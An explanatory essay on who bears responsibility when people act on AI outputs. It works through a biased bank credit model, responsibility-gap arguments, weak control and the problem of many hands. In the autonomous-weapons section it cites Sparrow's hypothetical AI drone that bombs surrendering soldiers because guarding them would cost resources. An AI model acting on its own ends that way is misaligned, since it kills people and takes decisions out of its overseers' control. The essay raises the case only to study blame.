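# Who Is Responsible When People and AI Systems Decide Together

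## What responsibility means when a person and a machine decide together

When a person acts on an AI system's output and the result harms someone, responsibility could fall on the company that built the system, the organisation that deployed it, the person who acted, the system itself, or no one. Philosophers and lawyers have argued over which it should be for about twenty years, and psychologists have run experiments on how people divide the blame and how much of it they accept themselves. Much of the disagreement arises because "responsibility" has several meanings.

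A bank buys a credit model from a software vendor. For each application, the model outputs a recommendation to lend or refuse, which a loan officer reads and signs. A year later, an auditor compares the files and finds that the bank has been refusing qualified applicants from one ethnic group protected by anti-discrimination law, while lending to other people with the same finances.

The officer says she followed the workflow the bank gave her. The vendor says its model only made recommendations and a person at the bank made every decision. The bank's managers cannot find a decisive act. Nobody there chose to turn people down for their ethnicity, and no single sign-off caused the harm. In the debate over responsibility, the vendor is usually called the developer, the bank the deployer and the officer the operator.

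### Five senses of responsibility

The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart listed four senses of "responsibility" in 1968: the responsibility that comes with a role, a cause's responsibility for its effect, the capacity to answer for one's acts, and liability. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) reworked the list for automated systems. Five senses from the two lists matter to the bank.

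Causal responsibility is the least demanding of them. Anyone who contributed to the outcome has it, whether or not they were at fault, including the officer, the vendor's engineers and the manager who approved the purchase. Because so many people can have it, it does little to settle who is to blame. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine, massively overdosed six patients and contributed to the deaths of three. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) lists among the causes software errors, poor testing, a bad interface, exaggerated claims about reliability and weak follow-up of accident reports. Leveson and Turner, who analysed the accidents, found it hard to blame any single person, because each failing might have killed no one without the others.

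A person is culpable, or deserves blame, if they did wrong and have no good excuse. According to Khomkhunsorn (2025), in *Meaningful Human Control and Responsibility Gaps in AI*, blame serves both to give wrongdoers what they deserve and to give everyone a reason to behave well in future. If everyone connected with the loans has a legitimate excuse, blame serves neither purpose, and the next vendor has less reason to test its model.

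Accountability is the duty to explain and justify an outcome to the people it affected or to an authority. A refused applicant who asks the officer why is owed an answer even if the officer did nothing wrong. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of a doctor who cannot explain her diagnosis to a patient because she reached it using a system whose workings she cannot explain. The duty of public agencies to explain themselves to a public forum is another form of accountability, which they treat separately because a government that buys private software may hand its discretion to outside analysts whose work citizens can hardly scrutinise.

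Active responsibility is forward-looking. Before the first application arrived, somebody should have made sure that the model would not do this, for instance by comparing its refusal rates between groups on old files. The vendor may have assumed that the bank would run that test, and the bank may have assumed that the vendor already had. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe such cases, in which engineers and managers look only at a system's technical benefits and do not see preventing harm as their job.

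Finally, liability is the legal duty to compensate or to undergo punishment. Some laws impose it without fault, so a court could order the bank to pay even after concluding that nobody there deserved blame. The money would help the applicants, but they still would not know why the bank refused them, and the model would keep running unless someone took up the active duty to fix it.

Authors use these labels differently. Khomkhunsorn points out that several philosophers write "accountability" for what he calls culpability. So two people who disagree over whether AI creates an "accountability gap" may be discussing different duties. The better-known phrase "responsibility gap" usually concerns culpability. It refers to a harm that seems to call for blame even though no one meets the conditions for deserving it.

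### When blame is fair

Khomkhunsorn imagines a man at a restaurant who finishes a drink that someone has secretly drugged. On the drive home, the drug takes away his coordination and awareness, and he loses control of the car and kills a pedestrian. He caused the death, but it would be unfair to blame him.

The driver does not deserve blame because he meets neither of two conditions for it. Under the control condition, a person deserves blame for an outcome only if they could have influenced it by acting differently. The driver could not, because the drug left him unable to steer properly. Under the knowledge condition, the person must also have known, or been in a position to know, what their act might cause. The driver had no reason to think himself unfit to drive when he got into the car.

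If he had ordered the drinks himself, he would have had no more control at the moment of the crash, but he would be culpable, because he could have foreseen the danger when he started drinking. So the two conditions should also be tested at earlier moments, since meeting them then may be enough. For the bank, this means looking at the months before the officer signs a refusal as well as the few seconds in which she signs it. In those months, managers chose the model, decided what her screen would show and set the number of files she had to clear in a day.

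Neither condition requires that anyone meant harm. Khomkhunsorn lists intention with control and knowledge as a usual element of culpability, but accepts that negligent or reckless people can deserve blame without it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds freedom to act, since we tend to excuse people who had no other choice. An officer who would lose her job for overriding the model is somewhere between free and forced, and it is simplest to treat her case as a question of how much control she has.

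The knowledge condition raises a difficulty in the loan case, because the person closest to the decision may know least about what is wrong with it. This kind of discrimination is a pattern across hundreds of files, and the officer sees one file at a time. Each refusal may look reasonable, so she could read every application carefully and still sign a year of discriminatory decisions. The bank holds all the files and could have found the pattern in an afternoon.

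What people can know also changes over time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an early case in which a programmer released a "worm", a piece of code that copies itself, onto the internet as an experiment, and it spread far faster than he had expected. Because worms were new, it was a serious question whether he had been negligent, but nobody would accept his surprise as an excuse now. Similarly, a bank that bought its first credit model before anyone had written about biased training data had a better excuse for not expecting biased results than a bank that buys one today.

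### Opacity and unpredictability

AI systems can be opaque and unpredictable, which makes these conditions harder to meet. A system is opaque when the person who must rely on it cannot understand why it produced an output. It is unpredictable when people cannot foresee its particular outputs, even if they can foresee their general kind. The two properties often occur together, as in the automated car that Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe. The car becomes unpredictable when new data change its behaviour, and it is opaque if the reasoning behind its actions is inaccessible to its controllers, its regulators or even its designers.

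Opacity and unpredictability can each occur without the other. A rule that anyone can read may still surprise the people who use it. Suppose the bank replaces the model with a rule to refuse anyone who has lived at their present address for less than two years. Any officer can read that rule. Then the bank opens a branch in a town where most people have only just moved back after a flood, and it has to refuse nearly every applicant. Someone could have predicted this, but only by thinking of such a town, and nobody did.

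Suppose instead that the bank keeps a large neural network, a model whose output comes from a great many learned numerical weights. After a year beside it the officer can guess its recommendation from the file almost every time. The bank's statisticians know that about three in every hundred of its refusals are mistakes, and the figure hardly moves from month to month. Yet none of them can say why it refused the woman who came in this morning. This system is opaque and, for most purposes, quite predictable. (A steady error rate does leave something unforeseen. The bank knows that about three of the next hundred refusals will be wrong, and it does not know whose.)

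The distinction between unpredictability and opacity matters because they weaken different kinds of responsibility first. Unpredictability weakens culpability by making outcomes harder to foresee. Opacity first weakens accountability, because the officer has no reasons to give. It can also weaken culpability, because someone who cannot see how a system arrives at its outputs will have trouble noticing that it has started to go wrong.

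"It's a black box" can describe at least three situations, including secrecy and a lack of expertise. Judges in several US states have used risk scores in parole and sentencing decisions. A 2016 investigation, which analysed one algorithm's scores for 7,000 defendants, showed that the judges did not fully understand how the probabilities were calculated. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this was partly because the algorithm was proprietary. Publishing it would have removed that obstacle, but a judge who lacks the expertise to follow a statistical formula would still need training or a good explanation.

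In the third situation, the system is too complex for anyone to follow. Andrada, Clowes and Smart, in *Varieties of Transparency*, observe that with neural networks and some other techniques, even the designers may be unsure precisely how the system produces an output. Even if the vendor published everything and the bank hired expert statisticians, the applicant would still get no proper answer. Andrada and colleagues do not think this excuses designers or owners, who can still disclose whatever would help to explain the system, though this may be difficult. They also stress that different people need different information. The loan officer needs to know when to distrust a recommendation, while a regulator will want refusal rates by group, so the same document may not serve both.

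A system is opaque to a person who has to rely on it without understanding how it works. The person may not understand it because its workings are secret, because they lack the expertise, or because it is too complex. A vendor who blames complexity may only be protecting a trade secret.

The word "transparent" can also mislead. Some philosophers call a tool transparent when its user stops noticing it and attends only to the task, as a practised driver stops noticing the steering wheel. Andrada and colleagues distinguish this from the transparency that lets people see into a system. A well-designed loan screen could be transparent only in the first sense, letting the officer work quickly and fluently without ever thinking about the model.

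### Responsibility from outside and from inside

The judgements discussed so far are made by other people, such as courts, newspapers and participants in experiments. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026), for example, examines how ordinary people judge cause, blame and foreseeability when a chain of events involving an AI system ends in harm. Self-attribution is a person's own judgement or feeling that an outcome is theirs to answer for. It is close to the sense of agency, which *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* defines as the experience of controlling one's actions and, through them, events in the world, but the two can differ. The officer may feel entirely in control of signing her name and still not regard the refusal as hers.

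People can feel more or less responsible than others think they are. The driver with the drugged drink will probably feel terrible for years about a death nobody blames him for, a feeling philosophers call agent-regret. Conversely, the loan officer may think the matter has nothing to do with her, even though the auditor thinks she was careless.

Khomkhunsorn argues that how a person feels about a decision made with a machine matters because accountability depends on it. To explain an action, a person has to see it as their own and connect it to reasons they had. As a system becomes more reliable, he argues, the people around it start to see it as an independent agent that can make decisions and bear responsibility by itself. They then distance themselves from its results and stop exercising their own accountability. Others can still blame them for carelessness, so they may remain fully culpable,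 but no one checks the next file, gives the applicant an honest account or corrects the error.

MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* describes growing evidence that AI weakens users' sense of responsibility for the consequences of decisions they make with it. This effect can easily be confused with misplaced trust, which can also lead people not to check a decision. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes*, which carried the automated Aegis defence system, mistook an Iranian airliner for a military aircraft and shot it down, killing 290 people. Two warships nearby had identified the aircraft correctly, but their captains did not dispute the cruiser's identification because they believed Aegis gave its crew information that they themselves lacked. Misplaced trust adequately explains their failure to check, even if they felt no less responsible.

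Khomkhunsorn also holds that external rules cannot give someone the inner sense of responsibility. This seems right about explanation and repair, which a resentful or indifferent officer will do badly. It is less convincing about checking, because the bank can require her to re-examine every twentieth refusal, and if she does so dutifully, she may catch the same error even if she feels nothing.

### The delusion of agency

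"Delusion of agency" has no settled definition. The nearest established idea comes from work on mental disorder. Petrolini (2020), in *Too Much or Too Little?*, describes disorders of agency as difficulties in assessing how responsible for, or involved in, an action or event one is. People can overestimate or underestimate this, and she connects such disturbances with symptoms that include pathological guilt and thought insertion, the experience that some of one's thoughts belong to someone else. The loan officer has no disorder, but she can make two mistakes that could be called delusions of agency in a looser sense.

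One mistake is to treat the machine as an agent that can answer for its acts. Suppose an applicant asks why the bank refused him, and the officer replies that the system decided. This is harmless as shorthand, but if she believes it, she has assigned responsibility to something that cannot apologise, pay damages or be dismissed. Khomkhunsorn reports wide agreement that AI systems are not moral agents, even among philosophers who grant them a more limited kind of agency. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that saying "the AI decided" subtly moves the locus of control and could shift responsibility away from the organisations that design, deploy and govern the system. Even the familiar term "algorithmic bias" can obscure the role of the people who chose the data. The warning is plausible, but the effect has yet to be well measured, and the same overview calls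 for controlled and long-term studies of how such language affects human agency.

The second mistake is to believe one controls an outcome when one does not. Suppose the officer conscientiously reads every recommendation and believes her signature protects applicants from a bad model. Her screen, though, shows only a score and the word "refuse", with no explanation of how the model produced them, and on the rare occasions when she overrides it, a second department restores the original recommendation. Her diligence therefore changes nothing, but when the auditor's findings arrive she may blame herself for refusals she could not have prevented.

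Her managers can be under the same illusion. They assure the regulator that a human reviews every decision, and they believe it because her signature is on every file.

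## The view that some harms leave no one responsible

If another department reverses the loan officer's overrides, she has no control over the refusals, and her managers may not know this. Everyone else involved in the loans may have an equally good excuse. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that machines that keep learning after they leave the factory would cause more and more harms for which nobody could fairly be blamed.

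### Learning machines

Matthias starts from ordinary machines. A manual describes what a machine will do, and an operator who uses the machine as the manual directs takes over control and responsibility from the manufacturer. Even a candle comes with a sort of unwritten manual. A man who burns his house down with a candle is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because nobody expects a candle to explode.

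A learning machine may do harm when neither its operator nor its programmer is at fault. Matthias imagines a Mars rover that photographs the ground it crosses, stores each picture with an estimate of how hard the crossing was, and uses these records to choose its route. The rover drives into a hole. The operator on Earth gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can say that the method was sound, the code was correct, and the rover was acting on records it had made after landing.

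The argument has five steps:

1. A person deserves blame for an outcome only if they had enough control over it and could have foreseen it. (This rests on neither opacity nor unpredictability.)
2. What a learning system does depends partly on what it learns after its designers have finished. (This is where the unpredictability comes from.)
3. So neither the maker nor the operator can foresee or control some of the system's acts. (This rests mainly on unpredictability, with help from opacity.)
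4. The system itself cannot deserve blame. (This rests on neither.)
5. So no one deserves blame for the harm those acts cause.

Opacity matters in step 3 because engineers who could see how an unpredictable machine worked might be able to correct it before it did any harm. Older "expert systems" stored their knowledge as explicit rules, so even if a system added a bad rule of its own, an engineer could read it and delete it. A neural network has no such rules to read, so engineers can only feed it test cases and watch the output. That may be enough if the network has stopped learning, but a network that is still learning keeps changing after it is tested. The argument is therefore strongest for systems that are opaque and still learning. Nyholm and Lang give opacity more weight and argue that "black box" AI in healthcare creates responsibility gaps.

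Philosophers who think a weaker kind of control is enough for blame reject step 1. Step 3 can also be challenged, because makers can often foresee that a system will sometimes fail, even if they cannot say when. Matthias discusses a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower by trial and error, and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer knew that such lifts make mistakes. Matthias replies that even if 97% of lifts ran within 1% of their best performance, this would not rule out errors or settle who was responsible for one.

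That reply is inadequate, since a drunk driver does not know whom he will hit either. A better defence comes from another of his examples, a system that diagnoses lung cancer in places with no experienced pathologist. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, which meant it would tell some healthy people that they had one. They foresaw those errors, but they had chosen the less dangerous kind, and no available system was free of error. If every alternative is worse, foreseeing a harm does not put anyone at fault. Matthias concedes, however, that a manufacturer might be to blame for selling a learning machine without warning buyers of its dangers.

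Losses for which no one is to blame are not new. If a technician on Earth steers a rover into a hole because of a sandstorm and a 20-minute signal delay, nobody blames the technician, and the public bears the cost. Such a loss is a responsibility gap only if blame seems due. Matthias imagines a robot dog that learns that galloping saves battery power and then runs into a small child. The child's parents are likely to want someone to answer for the injury, whereas nobody does for a lost rover.

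### Autonomous weapons

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, describes a pilotless aircraft, directed by an advanced AI, that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender. The AI has not misidentified them. Perhaps it has calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human who did this would face a war-crimes charge, so Sparrow asks who should be charged when an AI does it.

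Sparrow argues that the programmers are less responsible for what the aircraft does because they built it to make its own decisions, and the more an act stems from an agent's own ends, the less anyone else is responsible for it. An army could insist that the commander who ordered the mission answer for whatever followed, but Sparrow objects that the commander would then sometimes bear all the responsibility for acts he could not control. *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* (Danaher, 2017) quotes the passage containing this objection as the classic statement of the argument. Sparrow also rules out holding the machine responsible, because nobody can punish it.

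Sparrow adds the premise that someone must be answerable for each death in a just war, because killing people without anyone taking responsibility treats them like vermin. He accepts that accidents happen, but argues that armies should not use a weapon that typically leaves nobody responsible. Having a person approve each strike would avoid the problem for a time, but he expects the increasing speed of battle to push armies into dropping that safeguard. Matthias concluded from his own argument that society would have to change its moral practice and its laws, because he thought it could not do without learning machines.

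Sparrow's argument depends on a machine that is independent enough to relieve its programmers of responsibility, but not enough like a person to be held responsible itself. He thinks even very advanced machines would probably fall into this grey area, but he is describing systems with something like beliefs and desires of their own. A credit model has no ends of its own that could explain its refusals, so its designers cannot use its independence as an excuse. They would have to argue that they could not foresee what it would do.

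### The wish to punish

The families of the dead soldiers would probably want to see someone punished. Danaher (2016), in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, argues that as robots cause more harm, people will often want this and find nobody who deserves the punishment. He calls this a retribution gap. The gap is between people's psychological tendency to look for a culprit and the moral requirement, under retributive justice, that they punish only the deserving, and only as much as they deserve.

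Danaher thinks this gap is much harder to fill than the liability gaps lawyers had already discussed. A court can make a company pay for harm that was not its fault, and the money still compensates the victim. But punishing someone who does not deserve it violates the principle that the punishment was supposed to serve. People may punish a scapegoat anyway, or even attack the machines. After a self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, people in a city near Phoenix threw rocks at self-driving vans and slashed their tyres, apparently in retaliation.

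Kraaijeveld (2020), in *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)*, questions whether the wish to punish deserves so much respect. The paper offers a debunking argument, which undermines an intuition by explaining where it came from. If the argument succeeds, leaving the wish unsatisfied is not unjust. People could still act on the discredited intuition, though, so the risk of scapegoating would remain.

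### Four gaps

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think this debate has focused too much on blame. They distinguish four gaps in responsibility (culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility) and trace them to different causes.

Learning systems can open a culpability gap, but Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that bureaucracies and companies did so long before. Moral accountability can fail because a system is opaque or because the chain of people and software is so long that nobody knows whose reasons prevailed. On public accountability, they cite Virginia Eubanks's account of private contractors who could not or would not explain why systems that some US states used to allocate welfare benefits had failed.

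Active responsibility can fail when people recognise their duty to prevent harm but cannot carry it out. Soldiers with a new AI weapon may know that they must obey the laws of war but lack the training to do so, or the strength to resist pressure from their superiors.

An accountability gap can exist even when it is clear who is culpable, because the person at fault may be unable to explain what the system did. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that a commander with enough knowledge and training can be culpable for choosing to deploy an unpredictable system that then unlawfully kills civilians. The commander may still be unable to tell the families why the system attacked those people. Similarly, if the bank's managers had ignored a warning about the credit model, they would clearly be at fault, but the refused applicants would still not know why the model had rejected them.

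Conversely, engineers may work out afterwards exactly why a system failed, even though no one could have predicted the failure. Khomkhunsorn goes further and argues that there is no culpability gap, but considers the gaps in accountability and active responsibility urgent.

### When a gap might be welcome

The authors discussed so far mostly treat a responsibility gap as a loss, but Danaher (2022) argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that some gaps are worth having because they can spare people the burden of tragic choices. A choice is tragic in his sense when two moral obligations conflict and meeting one does not cancel the other. A doctor who can save only one of two patients may have good reasons for her choice, but she has still failed the other patient.

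Danaher explains why with a comparison from the philosopher Bernard Williams. Someone who thinks he married on a Friday, and then learns from a calendar that it was a Saturday, loses the false belief. Someone who wants to spend the summer both in Aruba and in New York, and goes to Aruba, may go on wishing he had seen New York. Moral conflicts are like the second case, and the doctor may feel guilty for years.

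People sometimes persuade themselves that such a choice was not tragic. They can also make it and live with the guilt, or pass it to someone else, who then carries the burden. Facebook's content moderators, for example, spare other users traumatic material by looking at it themselves. A machine, as far as anyone can tell, feels no distress, so if a hospital let one divide its budget between treatments, nobody would have to suffer over the decision. But this works only if people do not then hold the managers responsible, since that would return the burden to them.

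Danaher limits the claim to tragic choices, and to systems that we have good reason to think are reliable and that take account of the competing values. Danaher also warns that people who delegate too often may lose the ability to make moral decisions for themselves. The argument would not apply to a machine that could suffer over its choices.

The most serious objection comes from the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci, who argues that managers who let a machine divide the budget have still chosen the method for dividing it. They would have been responsible if they had divided the money themselves, and it is hard to see why using a machine should change that. Danaher replies with the example of two farmers who ask an arbitrator to divide a field. The farmers are responsible for asking him, but not for where he draws the line. The comparison does not help much, because the arbitrator, unlike a machine,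 can be held responsible for where he draws it.

Danaher's better answer is that nobody should be blamed for a tragic choice, even if they make it in person. But then the machine has not removed any deserved blame. It has only spared the managers some guilt and perhaps some unfair criticism. That may well be worthwhile, but it is a smaller benefit than the argument seemed to imply.

Organisations might also call an ordinary choice tragic to escape blame for it. Danaher accepts this risk, and wants open discussion of whether a choice really is tragic before anyone delegates it. He would use social insurance funds to compensate people for serious harm that nobody anticipated.

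### Whether the loan case contains a gap

The bank's refusals of qualified applicants were not tragic in this sense, because nobody was torn between two duties. Designing a credit model may well involve a tragic choice, since some standards of fairness conflict and no model can meet them all. But any culpability gap in the refusals must come from the failure of control and foresight that Matthias described.

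On the facts so far, there is no responsibility gap. The bank could have foreseen the bias and found it in its own files, and its managers' inability to find a decisive act proves little. The case looks a lot like the "problem of many hands", which *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) contrasts with a responsibility gap. The paper's example is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized outside Zeebrugge in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, someone else had failed to check them, and the ship was unstable to begin with. Several people were responsible, and the difficulty was in working out how much each of them was.

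A culpability gap would arise only if the facts were different. The vendor would need to have tested the model properly for discrimination, found none, and warned the bank about the risks it knew of. The model would need to have picked up the pattern while it continued learning at the bank. The bank would also need a good reason for using a model that keeps learning, or its managers would be to blame for choosing it.

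The bank must also have had no reasonable way to notice the problem. Suppose the law forbids it to record applicants' ethnicity, and the model has come to rely on something that correlates with ethnicity but that nobody would have thought to examine, such as the time of day people apply. The officer could not have noticed the problem either.

Even then, someone could object that discrimination is a familiar danger in lending, however it comes about. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* allows that there may be a gap when consequences are unforeseeable, but holds that people have a duty to consider what might go wrong with the things they use. Whether there is a gap here therefore depends on how much the bank had to foresee to be responsible. If knowing that a credit model might discriminate is enough, there is no gap unless running the model was still a reasonable risk. If the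 bank also had to be able to foresee roughly how the discrimination would arise, there may be a gap. The accountability gap arises without any of these changes to the story, as long as the model is opaque.

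## The view that people remain responsible, often several at once

In the altered loan case, the vendor tested its model and warned the bank, the model became biased later, and nobody at the bank could reasonably have noticed. Matthias's argument implies that this is a responsibility gap. Many philosophers disagree, for several reasons.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024) argue in *Artificial agents* that in each supposed responsibility gap, either some person deserves blame or the harm does not call for any. Others think the difficulty is that so many people have to answer for the harm that it is hard to know whom to ask.

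### Weak control

Matthias held that nobody has enough control over a learning machine to deserve blame for everything it does. Khomkhunsorn uses a distinction between strong and weak control, borrowed from the philosophers Himmelreich and Köhler, to work out how much control is enough. Strong control is full and direct, like a driver's control over an ordinary car. Weak control is partial or indirect, like that of a supervisor who can start a machine, watch it and switch it off, even if she cannot predict its next move. Khomkhunsorn argues that weak control is enough for blame. If so, a machine's independence does not excuse the people around it, because somebody nearly always has weak control.

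This may look like closing the gap by redefining a word. Himmelreich and Köhler would not object to that, because they think we should revise a concept when a different version would serve our purposes better. But gap theorists need not accept a revision whose main appeal is that it removes the gap. Showing that we already blame people who have only weak control is more convincing.

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that a commander who deploys an autonomous weapon can be responsible for what it does. It supports this with the case of a commander who arms a child and sends him to fight, and the child kills civilians. The commander could not control the child once the fighting began, but he knew the danger when he sent him. The paper also describes a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. She could not control the car during the seizure,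 but she had chosen to drive knowing she might have one.

Employers also have weak control. Suppose a delivery company's manager sets a schedule that drivers can meet only by speeding, and one driver hits a pedestrian. The manager deserves some of the blame, though he was nowhere near the van. If the driver had robbed a customer on impulse, the manager would probably deserve none, although he had the same power to instruct and dismiss the driver.

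A dog is more like a machine than an employee is, because a dog cannot deserve blame. An owner who lets a dog off the lead after it has snapped at several children is to blame if it then bites one. If the dog has been gentle for ten years and bites a child only because a wasp has just stung it, the owner probably is not to blame. The owner has the same control in both cases, but could have foreseen only the first bite.

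Weak control can be enough to satisfy the control condition, but it does not settle who is culpable. Khomkhunsorn sets the knowledge condition aside because people who deploy automated cars or weapons can foresee that these machines might kill someone. But foreseeing a possible harm is not enough for blame, because the risk must also have been unreasonable to take. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* treats the occupant of a self-driving car as a candidate for punishment if the car hits a cyclist, partly because the occupant knew that such accidents happen. Taxi passengers know the same about taxis, and nobody blames them for the driver's crashes.

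Gap theorists can accept all this and reply that weak control justifies only a small share of the blame. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks quote the philosopher Christian List, who warns that all the humans involved may together bear less responsibility than one person would for doing the same thing. The drone example in *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* makes this plausible. A soldier who shoots a terror suspect with a pistol is largely or entirely responsible for the death. Suppose he instead orders a drone to fire after it reports finding the suspect, but a manufacturing fault has made the report wrong and the drone kills someone else. Most people would probably consider him less responsible.

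The reply is right that weak control often justifies less blame, but that does not mean any blame is missing. A man who bit a child would deserve far more blame than the careless owner of a dog that bit one, and nobody thinks someone else must take the rest of the blame in the dog's case. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks call it the "anthropomorphic mistake" to assume that a machine's act calls for as much blame as the same act by an adult. They compare machines that cannot respond to moral reasons with young children, who do not deserve blame either.

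Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, argues that a military commander has a recognised role with duties attached, but there may be nobody in a comparable role when a self-driving car makes an error that its developers could not reasonably have predicted. This is a good reason not to generalise from commanders to everyone who uses AI, but it demonstrates a responsibility gap only if the error warrants blame.

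### Harms that are nobody's fault

Some harms do not call for blame. Khomkhunsorn, following an earlier paper by Hindriks and Veluwenkamp, counts a harm as blameless if the person who caused it did not intend it, was neither negligent nor reckless, and caused it through an accident entirely beyond their control. His example is a driver who kills a pedestrian while keeping to the speed limit and watching the road, because the pedestrian ran out too close for the driver to react.

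This death does not create a responsibility gap, because no one deserves blame for it. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks think people often conclude too quickly that someone must be to blame when something terrible happens.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks think people also overlook those who are indirectly to blame. In one of their examples, a machine at an industrial plant fails and injures a worker. The staff who run the plant have an excuse, because installing the safety measures was the job of the safety officers and facility managers, who failed to do it. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks call people in such positions "enablers". For a self-driving car, they would include the designers, manufacturer and regulators. This also answers the worry that companies could use machines to escape blame, since anyone who set up a machine for that purpose would be to blame for doing so.

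Veluwenkamp and Hindriks go further and argue that responsibility gaps, where a harm calls for blame but nobody can be blamed for it, are impossible. They reason that if blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame someone, and that there can be a reason to do something only if it is possible to do it. So if it is impossible to blame anyone, blame is not fitting.

This argument works only if "fitting" means that there is a reason to blame someone. A gap theorist could mean something weaker, for instance that the harm closely resembles wrongs we blame people for, and that its victims understandably want someone to blame. Danaher's retribution gap, which is the gap between people's wish to punish and what anyone deserves, is compatible with every step of the argument.

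In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Tigard also denies that technology has created a responsibility gap. He disagrees with pessimists who would ban or drastically scale back AI systems and with optimists who hope to bridge the gap, because both groups assume it exists. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* cites him on the worry that the supposed gaps may simply be accidents.

One can also accept that responsibility gaps exist but deny that they matter much. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, cites Königs and Danaher for the view that they may not be a problem at all. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* gives two reasons for this view. One purpose of holding people responsible is to prevent the harm from recurring, but if an algorithm ignores every application from a woman, a programmer may be able to fix it even if there is no one to punish. Another purpose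 is to affirm the victim's worth, which a funeral can also do.

The point about prevention is incomplete, because the prospect of blame gives people one reason to find the fault and fix it. The point about funerals is more persuasive for accidents than for crimes. A murderer treats the victim's life as if it did not matter, and punishing him rejects that idea. In a genuine accident nobody has treated the victim that way, so punishment serves less purpose.

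Khomkhunsorn expects gap theorists to reply that some deaths, such as those in war or medicine, are too serious to be nobody's fault. But the pedestrian's death was serious too, and the driver was still not at fault. A serious danger raises the standard of care. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks suggest that we may rightly accept less risk from machines than from people, because we forgive some human weaknesses that machines need not have. A driver dazzled by the sun may have a good excuse for a crash, but if the sun dazzles an automated car's cameras, the makers may have put the car on the road too soon. So the reply shows that fewer harms are blameless than one might think, but not that every harm is someone's fault.

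### Too many people to ask

In the problem of many hands, several people are at fault and it is difficult to divide the responsibility among them. The problem is older than AI, and the *Herald of Free Enterprise* disaster is one example. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* contrasts it with stepping in chewing gum on a city street, where one person dropped the gum but you will never find out who.

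Kiener argues that AI makes many people responsible, even when nobody is at fault. He uses "responsibility" to mean a duty to answer for what one has done, which is close to what Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call moral accountability. He argues that people have this duty if they caused or contributed to a harm and were already obliged to guard against that kind of harm. They may have it even if they took every precaution.

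His main example is Bernard Williams's lorry driver, who runs over a child through no fault of his own. If the driver told the parents that it was just bad luck and nothing to do with him, he would treat them with contempt. He owes them an account of what happened and an assurance that he was careful.

To explain why, Kiener draws on the legal philosopher John Gardner, who held that a reason does not disappear when we fail to act on it. A father who was going to take his children to the beach today, but could not, still has a reason to take them tomorrow or at least to apologise. The lorry driver can no longer avoid hitting the child, so he should do the next best thing, which includes answering to the parents. But the philosopher David Shoemaker thinks the driver has nothing to answer for, because the accident did not reflect any judgement of his.

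Kiener then applies the idea to a self-driving car. Carol, an engineer, designed its software to speed the car up when the road looks clear, but it occasionally mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, has fitted fuel-saving tyres that grip less well in the wet. One foggy day the car speeds up, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused the crash.

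Kiener holds that Carol and Dan must both answer for the whole crash. Following the philosopher Michael Zimmerman, he denies that responsibility is divided like a pie, with smaller slices when more people are involved. Someone who contributed less still has a duty to answer, though it may be weaker, and it may be reasonable to approach others first.

A real car also has testers, regulators, interface designers and safety consultants, so a crash could leave dozens of people answerable. Kiener thinks this creates a dilemma, because getting an answer from all of them is impractical and singling out a few would be arbitrary and unjust. Victims then have to choose among the people responsible, whereas Matthias thought they would find no one responsible.

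The dilemma seems less serious for demanding answers than for assigning blame. Questioning the best-informed engineer first does not punish her or excuse her colleagues, and a company can give one answer on behalf of hundreds of employees. Punishing one of several equally guilty people and letting the others go would be much harder to justify.

A gap theorist can object that Kiener has changed the subject, since Matthias was worried about blame. Kiener replies that once people reliably answer for the harm they cause, it is unclear why we would also need to blame anyone, unless their answers reveal a fault. That is a fair challenge, but the objection succeeds on its main point, because fifty people can have to answer for a harm without any of them deserving blame. An abundance of people who must answer therefore does not rule out a gap in blame.

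Gap theorists can also argue that many small faults may not together match the seriousness of the wrong done. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks raise this worry about companies, where a serious wrong can result from many lapses that are each too minor to deserve blame. If ten people each made a trivial mistake and a patient died, ten mild reprimands would seem a poor response.

Zimmerman's point about the pie does not help here, because a small contribution is different from a small fault. Deliberately supplying one of the ten ingredients of a poison is a small contribution but a terrible thing to do, while filing a report a day late is a small fault even if the patient would otherwise have lived. The philosopher David Copp suggests blaming the organisation itself, but Veluwenkamp and Hindriks point out that an organisation might be unable to respond to moral reasons, in which case it could not deserve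 blame.

In most organisations, though, it is somebody's job to keep small lapses from combining into a disaster, and failing at that job is more than a small fault. The argument is therefore strongest when the lapses occur in separate organisations and nobody is in charge of the whole system.

### The vendor, the bank and the officer

In the original loan case, the bank had weak control over the refusals all year because it could have switched the model off at any time. It could also have found the discrimination, so it is to blame. The vendor had most of its control before the sale, and it is to blame if it sold the model without testing it for discrimination. A person at the bank signed every decision, but this doesn't affect whether the bank or the vendor is to blame.

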